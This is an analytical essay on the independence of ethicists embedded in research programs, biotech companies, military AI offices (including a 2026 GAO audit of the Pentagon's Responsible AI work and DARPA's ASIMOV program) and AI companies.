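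Critics suspected that scholars would not criticize their funder. The program's defenders answered that grantees explored questions independently, and that a large community of people who understood genetics and watched it closely could influence policy more flexibly than a single commission. That community was probably the program's main product. One bioethicist who later moved into AI research credited the program with teaching geneticists to expect ethicists to be involved. The program also had some direct influence on policy. In 1993 a task force of its working group recommended that insurers not use genetic information to deny people health coverage.

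That working group was supposed to turn scholarship into policy for both agencies. The Joint NIH/DOE Committee that evaluated the program found the group's duties much too broad for any single body. It also thought that, given its role, the group should not have been a subcommittee of the agencies' own advisory committees.

Rabinow and Bennett (2012), in *Designing Human Practices*, make the more basic complaint that the project's funders agreed to support ELSI only if it worked "downstream" of the science, on the consequences of what geneticists had already decided to do. A grantee could study how employers might misuse a genetic test, for instance, but had no vote on whether to develop it. The complaint is fair about ELSI's lack of power, but it is weaker evidence that the program lacked independence, since geneticists had little reason to interfere with scholars who couldn't stop them.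 Other funders, including DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, still copied the model.

### The anthropologist at SynBERC

The National Science Foundation tried to bring ethics into research at an earlier stage. In 2006 it agreed to fund the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), a group of university laboratories led from Berkeley that aimed to make living cells as easy to engineer as electronics. The foundation made the award conditional on a "social implications" component, equal to the engineering and integrated with it. Rabinow and Bennett recall that neither the foundation nor the engineers knew what such a component would look like.

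Stephen Maurer, a lawyer, was the first to hold the post. He wanted a way to monitor "experiments of concern". He also wanted synthetic biologists to vote on rules for companies that make DNA to order, so that someone would check orders for sequences useful in making pathogens. According to Rabinow and Bennett, most of those involved thought the substance of his proposals was reasonable, but personalities clashed and people fought over who should set the rules. In June 2006 the center's director, Jay Keasling, and his colleagues pulled the proposals from a conference agenda at the last minute without telling Maurer.

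Keasling then invited Paul Rabinow, a Berkeley anthropologist, to handle ethics, and Ken Oye, an MIT political scientist, to handle policy. Their work, which they named Human Practices, became one of the center's four research divisions. Rabinow brought in Bennett and several doctoral students. They had access to the laboratories and published freely, but they couldn't make the engineers adopt anything.

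According to *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011), a *New York Times* report reprinted by GMWatch, Rabinow said he had proposed practical ways to improve security and prepare for disasters, in memos and in private conversations with Keasling, and that the center largely ignored them. In March 2010 the National Science Foundation criticized parts of the center's work on security and risk as "primarily observational in nature" and said it needed a new leader. Six months later the center gave Rabinow's post to Drew Endy, a bioengineer who was already its strategic director. Rabinow stayed as a researcher until he resigned in July 2011, complaining of "how profoundly irresponsible these guys are". Three of his doctoral students also left.

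Keasling said Rabinow hadn't done the job. The center's administrator, Kevin Costa, said the engineers had been waiting for Rabinow to lead while Rabinow waited for them to show more enthusiasm. Costa also complained that Rabinow never produced a handbook that scientists or companies could understand. Companies had asked how to communicate with the public in a disaster, and Costa said they never received any advice. Rabinow replied that a communication plan wasn't his responsibility.

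The engineers had some reason to be puzzled. Bennett (2011) explains in *Bio-fabrication* that the team wanted to design ethical "equipment", its translation of an ancient Greek word for preparation. The word suggested laboratory gear to the biologists. Balmer and Bulpin admired the project but warn that the book about it is hard to read. They report that some synthetic biologists thought the book was deliberately obscure, while others called it an undignified airing of dirty laundry.

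Obscurity can't fully explain these failures, because Maurer's proposals were very practical and they failed too. That account comes from Rabinow and Bennett, who had their own reasons to see a pattern. Bennett thinks technologists expected ethics to provide reassurance through communication, community building and public education. He later ran the ethics work at BIOFAB, a related facility, where one director described his contribution as "keeping the bioengineers from slipping into nerd rapture". The other director told him, less publicly, that he was there because it was useful.

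Sharp (2012), in *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science*, calls Rabinow's removal mysterious and largely unexplained. The foundation's criticism is an explanation, although its spokeswoman wouldn't discuss the reasons behind it. Regardless, the funder's condition protected the post but not Rabinow's place in it, and it left the center free to choose his successor. The center chose one of its own leaders to run work that was meant to question those leaders.

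The center's successor organization, EBRC, gives a favorable account of the later years. Its *Synberc (Synthetic Biology Research Center)* credits the center's "Policy & Practices" group with leading examples of responsible research in areas such as biosafety, regulation and ownership. The quarrel also caused some difficulty for social scientists elsewhere. Balmer and Bulpin write that natural scientists and engineers sometimes used Rabinow's name as shorthand for their worries about having people like him around.

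### Geron's ethics board

Geron, a California biotechnology company, had been paying university scientists to isolate human embryonic stem cells. The work required destroying embryos, and the federal government didn't fund it. According to *Geron Corporation and the Role of Ethics Advice* (Eaton, Farquharson and Ozawa, 2004), the company's managers foresaw a public fight and suggested an outside board to evaluate the methods and goals of the research. Thomas Okarma, the vice president for research, set up the board in 1998.

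The board had five members, all trained in religious as well as secular ethics. Its chair, Karen Lebacqz, taught at a seminary in Berkeley. The United Church of Christ's *UCC ethicist advises on guidelines for human cell cultivation* (1998) summarizes its six conditions for the research:

- Scientists must treat the cells with the respect due to human tissue.
- Women and couples who donate embryos must give full consent and understand the commercial possibilities.
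- The research must not involve cloning.
- It must meet accepted standards for human and animal research.
- It must proceed with concern for global justice, so that poor countries benefit too.
- A hospital or university review board should approve it, as well as an ethics board like Geron's.

In January 1999 Lebacqz told the National Bioethics Advisory Commission that the board had no staff, that she had drafted the statement the night before a meeting, and that the members had about five hours to revise it.

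According to another member, the theologian Ted Peters, Geron first told the board that the scientists would use only low-grade embryos that couldn't develop. The members later learned that the embryos could, in principle, have become children, and they settled for the argument that in practice nobody was going to implant them. That may be a good argument, but the board had to find it after the company's first account turned out to be wrong. With five members and no staff, the board was also poorly equipped to check the company's next account.

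The board did publish its reasoning in an academic journal, where outsiders could argue with it. *Research with Human Embryonic Stem Cells* (Lebacqz, Mendiola and colleagues, 1999) reported the board's unanimous view that scientists could do the research ethically under certain conditions. Lebacqz also warned the commission that shareholders' interests and the pursuit of profit made it harder to share the benefits fairly, so evidently nobody had told her to keep quiet. Soon afterward Geron acquired the ability to clone tissues and animals, which didn't necessarily breach the board's conditions but gave Okarma reason to reconsider the board's mandate.

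Elias (2001) reported in *Absent federal oversight, stem cell companies police themselves* that neither Geron nor its competitor Advanced Cell Technology had to follow its board's advice. Both companies paid members a small daily fee and expenses. Advanced Cell's chief executive, Michael West, said shareholders would think him irresponsible if he gave the board a veto. Ronald Green, the Dartmouth religion professor who chaired that board, said his power was that he could protest publicly if the company broke the guidelines. But Green gave the Associated Press only a synopsis of them, so outsiders would have found it hard to recognize a breach. One guideline required the company to destroy embryos before they were 15 days old. By then, Elias noted, the cells had begun to specialize and were losing their value to scientists anyway.

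### Paying for a conscience

One member of Green's board resigned in protest. Boyce (2001), in *And now, ethics for sale?*, reports that Glenn McGee, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, left in October 2000 after learning that Advanced Cell was cloning endangered animals. In his letter, McGee complained that the company made no systematic effort to keep the board informed. Green answered that the company had convened the board to consider human embryos, not animals. Both statements can be true, since a company can limit what its advisers learn just by defining their subject narrowly.

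Carl Elliott, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, thought the whole arrangement was wrong because it let ethicists sell moral credibility to companies. To him it looked like bribery, or at least would look that way to everyone else. His stronger argument applies even if the ethicists aren't corrupt. Rampton quotes him as saying that if bioethicists have to choose often enough between their scholarship and their funders, "the funders will eventually win out". Boyce gives the example of the drug company Eli Lilly, which gave the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, $25,000 a year and stopped after the center's journal criticized the company's antidepressant Prozac.

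Arthur Caplan, who directed the bioethics center at the University of Pennsylvania, defended taking company money and wanted more of it. He argued that much of the most controversial science was happening inside companies, so ethicists had to talk to the people doing it. He thought bioethicists could manage their conflicts of interest, just as newspapers stay balanced while taking money from advertisers. He passed his consulting fees to his center. Researchers there said they were about to publish findings critical of deCODE genetics, a company that had funded them.

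*Pharma Buys a Conscience* (Elliott, 2001) lists nine companies that supported Caplan's center, including Geron. Like a newspaper with many advertisers, the center could lose one backer. But companies in related industries share some interests, and the center might still hesitate to offend all nine. An advisory board, by contrast, serves a single company. Caplan also sat on Advanced Cell's advisory board and resigned. According to Christianity Today, he said the company was using his name without seeking his advice.

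In 2002 a task force of two American professional societies for bioethics agreed with Caplan. It said companies should be encouraged to hire bioethicists as paid consultants, because the field could affect what companies did only by taking part in the conversation, and it approved of consultants advertising their services. Critics objected that the companies paying these consultants stood to profit from a favorable opinion. Companies also keep their research confidential, so if a company paid a consultant for an agreed opinion, nobody else might ever know.

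Caplan and the task force were right that advisers need inside access to give useful advice, but the company doesn't have to choose and pay them. It could give the same access to an ethicist from a common pool like Gujarat's. Few companies would volunteer for this, which is some evidence for Elliott's view of what companies were buying when they paid ethicists.

In *Under advisement*, Green still defended the work, saying it kept faculty at the cutting edge and helped companies apply science ethically. But even he had earlier told Boyce that company funding might blunt the field's "critical edge".

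### Ethicists in AI research teams

American funders of biomedical AI now often require an ethics component, as the National Science Foundation did at SynBERC. In a 2026 paper, researchers who interviewed 17 people in two large, federally funded consortia reported many of the same problems. The funding documents called for "ethically sourced" data, but one ethicist said nobody knew what that meant. Continued funding depended on data collection milestones, so data collection took priority. One ethics team planned a community council to advise on data collection, but its budget arrived so late that the council couldn't meet for a year, and by then collection had begun.

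One funder also treated ethicists as interchangeable. When reviewers gave a project's ethics team a low score, the agency replaced it with a higher-scoring team from a proposal it had rejected. The new team joined a project it hadn't helped design, with colleagues who hadn't chosen it. In some projects the ethicists held office hours, but people rarely came with ethical questions. When the consortium was about to release data that raised privacy concerns, one ethics team wrote a statement about the release, using hours meant for the research it had promised.

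Some ethicists did better, usually because the project's leader wanted to hear from them, so their influence depended on the goodwill of the person they might need to contradict. The interviews cover only two consortia, and nearly half of the interviewees were ethicists, who may overestimate how much a project loses by ignoring them.

The interviewers didn't measure whether the ethicists changed the data or the AI models. Burema's reflections and the study of Google's workshops don't show this either, so the closest evidence is still the older laboratory studies that Lange and colleagues cite.

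A funder with dozens of projects could run a better test by randomly assigning ethicists to join some teams before the design is fixed and others a year later, then comparing the teams' consent forms, the data they collected and the features they dropped. At least one agency has shown it is willing to move ethics teams between projects.

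## How independent are ethicists in military AI programs?

Ethicists who work on military AI have little formal independence in the United States, Britain or France. The American public record is the longest, and it contains no clear case of the Defense Department silencing an ethicist. The department adopted ethical principles that an outside board had drafted largely in the open, and gave an office the job of applying them. It later moved that office down the hierarchy, left most of its ethics posts empty and redefined "Responsible AI", its name for the effort.

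### Five principles

In July 2018 the Defense Department asked the Defense Innovation Board, an outside committee that advises the secretary of defense, to propose ethical principles for military AI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the board. The board's *AI Principles* describes a year of work that included three sessions with outside experts, two public hearings and 13 meetings of a working group inside the department. The board tried to invite both opponents and supporters of the department.

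The law also required some openness from the board. As a federal advisory committee, it had to announce public meetings in the Federal Register, and it had to cancel a hearing when a government shutdown closed the Register's office in January 2019. By comparison, the psychologists' task force of 2005 did much of its work on a private email list.

In October 2019 the board proposed five principles:

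- Responsible: people use appropriate judgment and remain answerable for what AI systems do.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people.
- Traceable: technical experts understand how a system works, and others can audit its methods and data.
- Reliable: each system has a defined use, and the department tests its safety and security within that use for as long as it is in service.
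- Governable: a system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic mechanism can shut it off if it starts to escalate a conflict unintentionally.

Before the board finished, more than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian officials met to "cross-examine" the draft. The board credits them with helping it to protect ethical use "without compromising mission effectiveness". Its account of the session doesn't list the changes, so readers can't tell whether the officials removed wording because it was unworkable or because it was inconvenient. The board does explain one trade-off in a footnote. It considered requiring the department to be able to disable any AI system completely, but decided against this because the department already uses weapons that nobody can call back after a certain point, and a higher standard for AI might constrain the department. The argument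 is defensible, though it favored the department.

The board also called the department "a deeply ethical organization" and said the principles weren't meant to restrict its capabilities. An adviser who had been culturally captured in the way Kwak described might write this, but so might one who sincerely admired the people in uniform. The wording of the assignment probably mattered more, because the department had asked for principles to guide its use of AI, which left the board little room to say that the department shouldn't develop certain weapons at all. Still, the board wrote that the department should not use a system if deploying it fully could lead to unintended harm.

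The secretary of defense adopted principles under the same five headings in February 2020. Some of the wording was softer, such as a promise to "minimize" unintended bias where the board had written "avoid". Still, few of the bioethics commissions got so much of what they asked for within four months. But the secretary adopted the principles by memo, and any later secretary can replace them the same way.

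### The office that applies the principles

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers the later history in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026. In May 2021, the deputy secretary of defense reaffirmed the principles and set out Responsible AI as the way to apply them. A 2022 plan listed 64 tasks, including one for the parts of the department to appoint Responsible AI leads.

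From the start, Responsible AI was meant to speed up the use of AI. According to the 2022 plan, it would build trust and overcome hesitation, so people would adopt AI faster. Officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division, the central staff for this work, was responsible for accelerating adoption through rigorous testing and monitoring, and for "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers".

A military AI division can sensibly treat ethics work as a way to get systems fielded, since soldiers won't rely on a targeting tool they distrust, and thorough testing is a good way to earn their trust. But that goal also gives the staff a reason to count each fielded system as a success. An ethicist who recommends against fielding one is then working against the division's stated purpose.

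The division belongs to a larger AI office that has changed its name and its place in the department several times. It began in 2018 as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, under the department's chief information officer. In December 2021 the department created its successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which reported directly to the deputy secretary. The DoD Inspector General found that the directive defining the new office's role was still a draft in June 2024, and that the rest of the department didn't have a clear definition of the office's responsibilities.

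On August 14, 2025, the deputy secretary placed the AI office under the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the message to the armed forces was "This isn't a priority." The department said the move would unite AI research with deployment and get new tools to the troops sooner. The AI office's announcement, CDAO (2025), also said it would speed up the department's use of AI.

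Shanahan was worried about AI in general, not ethics, so the move isn't evidence that anyone wanted to weaken the ethicists. But an objection from the Responsible AI staff now has to pass an official responsible for developing technology before it reaches the deputy secretary. The Defense Innovation Unit, which is separate from the board, used to report to the same under secretary, and senior officials said this had "impeded" its influence, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress responded by ordering the unit's director to report directly to the secretary, and it could do the same for the AI office or for the Responsible AI staff alone.

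### The audit of October 2026

GAO reviewed the department's Responsible AI work and found it understaffed. A 2023 memo authorized ten positions, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials said the AI office was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" while it was restructuring. As Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) points out, GAO doesn't say which seven positions were vacant, so the ethicist position may or may not have been filled.

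The Defense Innovation Board had recommended a senior committee under the deputy secretary to make sure that AI projects followed the principles. But the main group for coordinating Responsible AI was a working-level council, set up in 2021, which didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight system and had difficulty learning what others were doing. The council has met since, but it has no charter saying what it is for or how often it should meet, and GAO warns that it "is at risk of lapsing again".

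The 2022 plan was also running late. In April 2026, about 55% of its tasks were complete, with 29 of 64 unfinished. The department's target had been 76% by the end of fiscal year 2025. Even the finished tasks are little evidence of changed practice, because an office can complete a task by publishing a guide that nobody follows. Bureaucracy Times reports that the AI office hadn't developed measures of whether Responsible AI was being put into practice.

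Meanwhile, the department was using more AI. Its officials counted 378 uses in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one use each. In four cases, respondents said that none of the system's requirements matched the tenets of Responsible AI. Three respondents didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the output of the system in service, but nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to. GAO stresses that ten cases can't represent all 378, and respondents had some reason to present their own programs favorably.

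The empty Ethics Advisory Board held up federally funded IVF research, but vacancies in the Responsible AI Division don't hold up AI projects, because the division supplies guidance and leaves most of the work to the rest of the department. Officials who want fewer objections can therefore leave positions unfilled instead of overruling the division. GAO's findings don't show that anybody intended this. A hiring problem during a reorganization could explain the vacancies, and the AI office may have been short of people elsewhere too.

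GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed to both in an email. EconoTimes listed both recommendations as still open on October 24. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out some AI recommendations that had been open since before this audit.

GAO is much more independent than the staff it examined. It works for Congress, though it can't make the department hire anyone. Outsiders learned about the empty posts and missed meetings because GAO published its conclusions.

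### A new meaning for "Responsible AI"

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy, under the department's secondary name, the Department of War. The memo, Department of War (2026), has a section on clarifying Responsible AI, with the subtitle "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth gave four instructions in it:

1. The department must not use AI models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. Hegseth gave the AI office 90 days to establish tests of objectivity.
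2. It must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".
3. Within 180 days, every contract for AI services must include standard language allowing "any lawful use".
4. The AI office must make all the department's existing AI policy agree with the memo.

None of these instructions repeals the five principles, and in October GAO still described Responsible AI as the way the department applies them. The first instruction overlaps with the old principles, since a model that gives distorted answers isn't reliable. But the emphasis has changed a great deal. Hegseth's section is about what might stop the department from using an AI system, whereas the board in 2019 was concerned with what might go wrong when the department used one.

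Suppose the ethicist in the earlier targeting example had worked on the Responsible AI staff throughout this period. In 2025 she could have argued that the program should keep a supplier's ban on certain uses of its model as an extra safeguard. A year later the same argument would have conflicted with the definition of her program, though nobody would have rejected her advice, threatened her job or edited her memo. The six conditions of independence don't cover this change, because they protect an adviser's conclusions but not the standard she has to apply.

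A government is entitled to change its policy, and Hegseth, unlike an ethicist, answers to an elected president. What risks the armed forces should accept is also properly a political choice. The danger is that the reviews keep their old name after their content has changed. A legislator who hears that a system passed a Responsible AI review may then assume that the review applied the 2019 principles.

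Other parts of the strategy leave less room for objections. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not based on a statute. The ethical principles came from a secretary's memo, so the board could apparently waive a rule that rests only on them. Hegseth also told the AI office to report every month on how fast its main projects were deploying. An official who refuses the office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days, but the memo places no such duty on a manager who rejects an ethical objection.

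Contract language allowing "any lawful use" is especially a problem for ethicists because most of their advice concerns things the law allows. Military lawyers already judge whether a strike is legal, so an ethicist is useful mainly when a strike is legal but may still be wrong. The language applies to suppliers, and the department can still set stricter limits on itself, but someone inside would have to ask for them.

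The department's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows that the department thinks it should set those limits itself. It designated the company a supply chain risk after the two disagreed about restrictions on how the armed forces could use Claude. On October 13, 2026, Anthropic asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to that designation, according to Bot Mutiny. The department has a reasonable argument that a private company shouldn't decide military policy. But if the department wins, its own rules become more important, and the people responsible for advising on them hold three of ten posts.

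The White House has used somewhat more cautious language than Hegseth. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls for faster adoption, but also for responsible use and for systems that people can steer and control. These aims are close to what the 2019 board meant by "governable", and an ethicist inside the department could cite them.

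### DARPA's advisers

DARPA brings in ethicists earlier, while engineers are still designing a technology. It supported a 2014 National Academy of Sciences study that recommended a way to assess the ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) of military research. DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024) reports a practical reason for this work from Stefanie Tompkins, DARPA's director at the time. She said that policymakers often have too little information about a new technology, and so end up simply accepting it or banning it. To show how hard prediction is, she said that people in the early days of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, foresaw online games but not social media.

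DARPA involves ethicists in three ways. The first is a visiting post for a scholar of ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI). Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, was the first to hold it, and in May 2024 the agency was taking applications for the 2025 scholar. A visitor with a university career has less to lose than an employee by becoming unwelcome at the agency. But DARPA still picks the visitor, and because the post is temporary, the visitor may leave before a program produces anything worth objecting to.

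The second arrangement is a group of outside advisers attached to a program. DARPA's *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024) gives the example of Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA), a now-ended program to find faster ways to tell hostile people from everyone else in a crowded city. Experts in law and ethics advised the program's manager and the contractors on problems their work might cause and how to reduce them.

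Early advice could make a difference in a project like URSA. A system might treat a person who ignores a warning as a threat. An ethicist could ask at the design stage what it would do with someone who is deaf, or too frightened to move, and the engineers could change the test before building anything around it. A report written after the system was finished would come too late for that. The weakness is that the advice goes to the program manager, who wants the program to succeed. DARPA also cites a later program, In the Moment, which tries to measure how closely an algorithm's decisions match those of a trusted human decision-maker. The agency's examples show that it sought advice, but not which designs changed as a result.

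The third arrangement is to make ethics the subject of the research. DARPA's Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) program develops tests of how well autonomous weapons can follow ethical standards. Contractors simulate situations of increasing moral difficulty and measure a system's performance against the Defense Department's five ethical principles for AI. DARPA requested $5 million for the program in 2024, with $22 million to follow in 2025.

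The New Republic reported around the end of 2024, when the work was just starting, that DARPA had divided the money among several applicants, including Raytheon's parent company, RTX, and Lockheed Martin, two of the world's largest arms manufacturers. A philosopher from a losing team called this "kind of an Onion headline", because a company would be working out the ethics of weapons it was going to make. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for limits on military robots, was less surprised. He said "I mean, they do anyway" when asked whether he worried that contractors might set the ethical terms for their own weapons.

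Asaro also doubts that the research can work. He argued that ethics isn't like chess and that people develop moral character over a lifetime, partly through bad decisions. Crootof answered that DARPA doesn't assume a computer can capture ethics, but thinks it would be useful to find out "more definitively whether or not we can". This is a good reason to fund the research, particularly at an agency where, by one former director's estimate, 85 to 90 percent of projects fail. A clear negative result would give the department a strong reason not to leave ethical decisions to machines.

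A company that sells autonomous weapons has a conflict of interest when it designs DARPA's tests of whether machines can meet an ethical standard. It benefits if the tests show that they can, and benefits more if the tests suit its own products. Pollution auditors in Gujarat had a similar conflict, although they only measured the plants' emissions and didn't also write the legal limit. Arms manufacturers do know how the weapons work, which many philosophers don't. DARPA could use that knowledge and reduce the conflict by having teams with nothing to sell design the scenarios, or at least re-run a random sample of each company's tests.

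The New Republic suggests that the small, divided awards mean DARPA's leaders expect the research to fail. That is possible, but an agency might also divide an award to compare several approaches to an unsolved problem.

### The British panel and the French committee

Britain's Ministry of Defence formed an AI ethics advisory panel in 2021, while it was writing its policy on military AI. The members come from universities, industry and civil society. The ministry's second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, chairs the panel, which has no formal power to make decisions, according to the ministry's 2022 policy. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons urged the ministry to let the panel examine how the armed forces applied their ethical principles. The committee also wanted the ministry to publish the panel's terms of reference, agendas and minutes.

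France's Defence Ethics Committee started work in January 2020 under Florence Parly, then minister of the armed forces. It is a standing body of civilian and military members, and it covers more than AI. Its first published opinion, in December 2020, was about enhancing soldiers' bodies. Its first chairman, Bernard Pêcheur, came from the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court.

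| Condition | US Responsible AI staff | British panel | French committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The department hires them | The ministry chooses members | The minister chooses members |
| Removal | The department can restructure the office | No protection in statute | No protection in statute |
| Pay | The department's budget | Run by the ministry, though members have other careers | Run by the ministry, with some members from the armed forces |
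| Access | Uneven, with some tools missing from classified systems | Consulted on policy | Military members know the subject from inside |
| Publication | Mostly internal | Mostly internal | Some opinions published in full |
| Duty to respond | None in the 2026 strategy | None in statute | None in statute |

The French committee does best on publication. In April 2021 the ministry published the committee's opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons, including its reasoning. The committee said France should not use fully autonomous weapons, which could change their own rules of operation and act without a commander assessing the situation. It thought partly autonomous weapons were acceptable under certain conditions. These can perform some critical tasks by themselves, such as identifying or attacking a target, but only within limits that a commander has set. The committee also supported further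 research on autonomy.

The opinion had a visible effect. France took the same distinction to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, where it argued for banning the first kind and regulating the second. That is more influence than most advisers have, but it is a weak test of independence, because the committee mostly gave the government better reasons for a position it already held. Parly had said in 2019, before the committee existed, that France would not build "killer robots", and the armed forces wanted to continue developing weapons with some autonomy. A much harder test would be whether the committee would tell France to give up a weapon that its generals wanted, and whether the ministry would publish that opinion.

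The two European bodies are also easy to consult without much consequence, because both deal mainly with general policy, and the British panel wasn't set up to approve individual systems. An ethicist who wants to stop a particular targeting tool needs to see it, and neither body offers a public example of an ethicist who did.

### What secrecy hides

In November 2026 the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the office's head, as saying the department has "moved beyond experimental prototypes". Existing programs and partnerships continue under the new name. The renaming doesn't change any AI law or, by itself, affect the ethicists.

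The new website does make them harder to find. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the leadership page now lists only Stanley and a deputy, while earlier versions named other officials. Pentagon spokespeople wouldn't describe the office's current structure or confirm who was in charge of the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI software for command and intelligence. An outsider can't tell from the website whether the Responsible AI Division still exists, who leads it or whether anyone has filled the seven posts.

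The military has good reasons for secrecy. A detailed ethical objection to a targeting system would often describe how the system makes mistakes, which an enemy could exploit. An organization chart seems less useful to an enemy, particularly one that the office used to publish.

Secrecy also limits reviewers. A Marine Corps respondent told GAO that the Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where some of the most consequential work presumably takes place. Companies also didn't tell the Air Force enough about the data and algorithms in their models. Hegseth's strategy has a classified annex of projects to accelerate. An ethicist would need the right clearance to know what they were, and even then couldn't discuss them with outside colleagues.

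The public record doesn't show how often ethicists have recommended against fielding an AI system, or whether a commander has ever followed such a recommendation. A long absence of public objections could mean that the ethicists have come to share the department's outlook, that managers ignore them, or that they privately persuade managers to drop the worst ideas. Defenders of embedding ethicists often believe the last explanation, and they may sometimes be right.

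The department could give outsiders some evidence of how independent its ethicists are without describing any weapon. Each year it could publish the number of systems its ethicists reviewed, the number of written objections they made, and how many of those received a written answer. Legislators with security clearances could read a sample of the objections.

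## What happens to ethics staff inside AI companies?

Confidentiality agreements keep many company ethicists as quiet as military ones, but some have talked to researchers. Two interview studies, from 2023 and 2024, describe ethicists whose colleagues mostly liked and agreed with them but in many cases launched the product without the changes the ethicists wanted.

### Persuasion without authority

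For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They contacted more than 150 people, but many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four participants wouldn't let the interviewer record them, and all participants have pseudonyms in the study.

Engineers and product managers were generally friendly to ethics staff. Kate, a doctoral student who had held several such jobs, said everyone told her they were happy to help. But ethics staff usually couldn't require a review, pay for better data or delay a launch, so they had to persuade people who could. Dave would find out who had the most influence on a team and get that person into the meeting. Ayesha limited how much she messaged engineers to avoid annoying them. Ali and colleagues call these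 workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they try to change an institution without authority over it.

Siva, a director at a large technology company who didn't work on ethics, said he had never needed to consult the fairness team because a small team couldn't audit every product and each product team had its own standards. He said ethical problems rarely came up because the company was "well-managed". He was surely right about what a small team can do, but academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

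Ali and colleagues explain this as decoupling, a gap between an organization's formal policies and what it does. The idea comes from 1970s sociology. In a standard example, a school principal announces a new teaching policy but isn't in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. Similarly, an AI company can publish a fairness principle, and even run fairness tests, without the results changing what it sells. Unlike ethics washing, decoupling doesn't require dishonesty, and the executive who set up the fairness team may have been sincere in announcing it.

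Ethics work had become more routine by the time of the second study. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who had worked on AI ethics in industry within the previous three years. Many had spread standard documents, release procedures and reusable software tools through their companies. They had much less success in changing the products, because they had no authority over them and found it hard to make harms that hadn't happened yet seem real.

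Ethics staff did persuade teams by arguing that a regulator would soon require a change or that it would make the product better. Kate very rarely used words like "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them build a better product. This is a sensible way to get engineers to listen, but some harmful products are legal and work exactly as intended, and an ethicist who talks only about compliance and quality has no argument against them. The title of the 2024 study refers to this problem. Startups call the simplest version of a product they can sell a "minimum viable product", and Ahlawat and colleagues think companies have settled for ethics of the same kind.

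They also point to a precedent in privacy. Companies hired chief privacy officers, wrote extensive documentation and trained their staff. Ari Waldman, a legal scholar they cite, contends that privacy workers were so constrained that their efforts ended up serving the companies' surveillance of users. His judgment of a whole profession is harsh, but it is a reason not to treat a growing ethics department as proof of growing influence.

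Both studies describe companies as they were between roughly 2020 and 2024, before AI developers began recruiting philosophers into senior posts. Frustrated staff may also have been more willing to be interviewed. Interviews also can't show how often objections succeed. The closest figure comes from a 2022 survey of algorithm auditors, cited by Ali and colleagues, in which 80% had made recommendations that were never carried out. That figure includes any auditor who had this happen even once, so it doesn't show how often recommendations fail. Newer research hasn't filled the gap. The 2026 analysis of Google's ethics workshops, for instance, had no formal measure of outcomes.

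### How an objection dies without a refusal

Suppose a company is about to launch a chatbot that remembers its users' moods and messages them if they stay away for two days. The company's ethicist worries that lonely people will come to depend on it, so she wants a three-month study of heavy users before the launch.

1. She learns about the feature six weeks before the launch date, when the team has already trained the model. The product manager thinks the study is a great idea and schedules it for afterward.
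2. The feature raises daily use, which is the number the company judges the manager by. The ethicist has collected a dozen worrying conversations. The manager asks how much dependence is too much, and she has no figure to give.
3. The company reorganizes and moves the manager to another product. The new manager never promised a study and doesn't know why anybody wanted one.
4. A vice president who cares about the subject could still order it. But that would mean interfering with a colleague's successful product, and the vice president has a launch of their own next month. The ethicist decides to save the favor for something worse.

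Interviewees described each of these steps. Teams often came to the ethics staff after they had trained a model, and one ethics worker with a background in philosophy wondered why they always came so late. Engineers who received a fairness tool asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%. James, an intern at a company that made its money from users' attention, had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it, and he never saw evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months. Morgan, a former engineer, said that sometimes no vice president would defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch.

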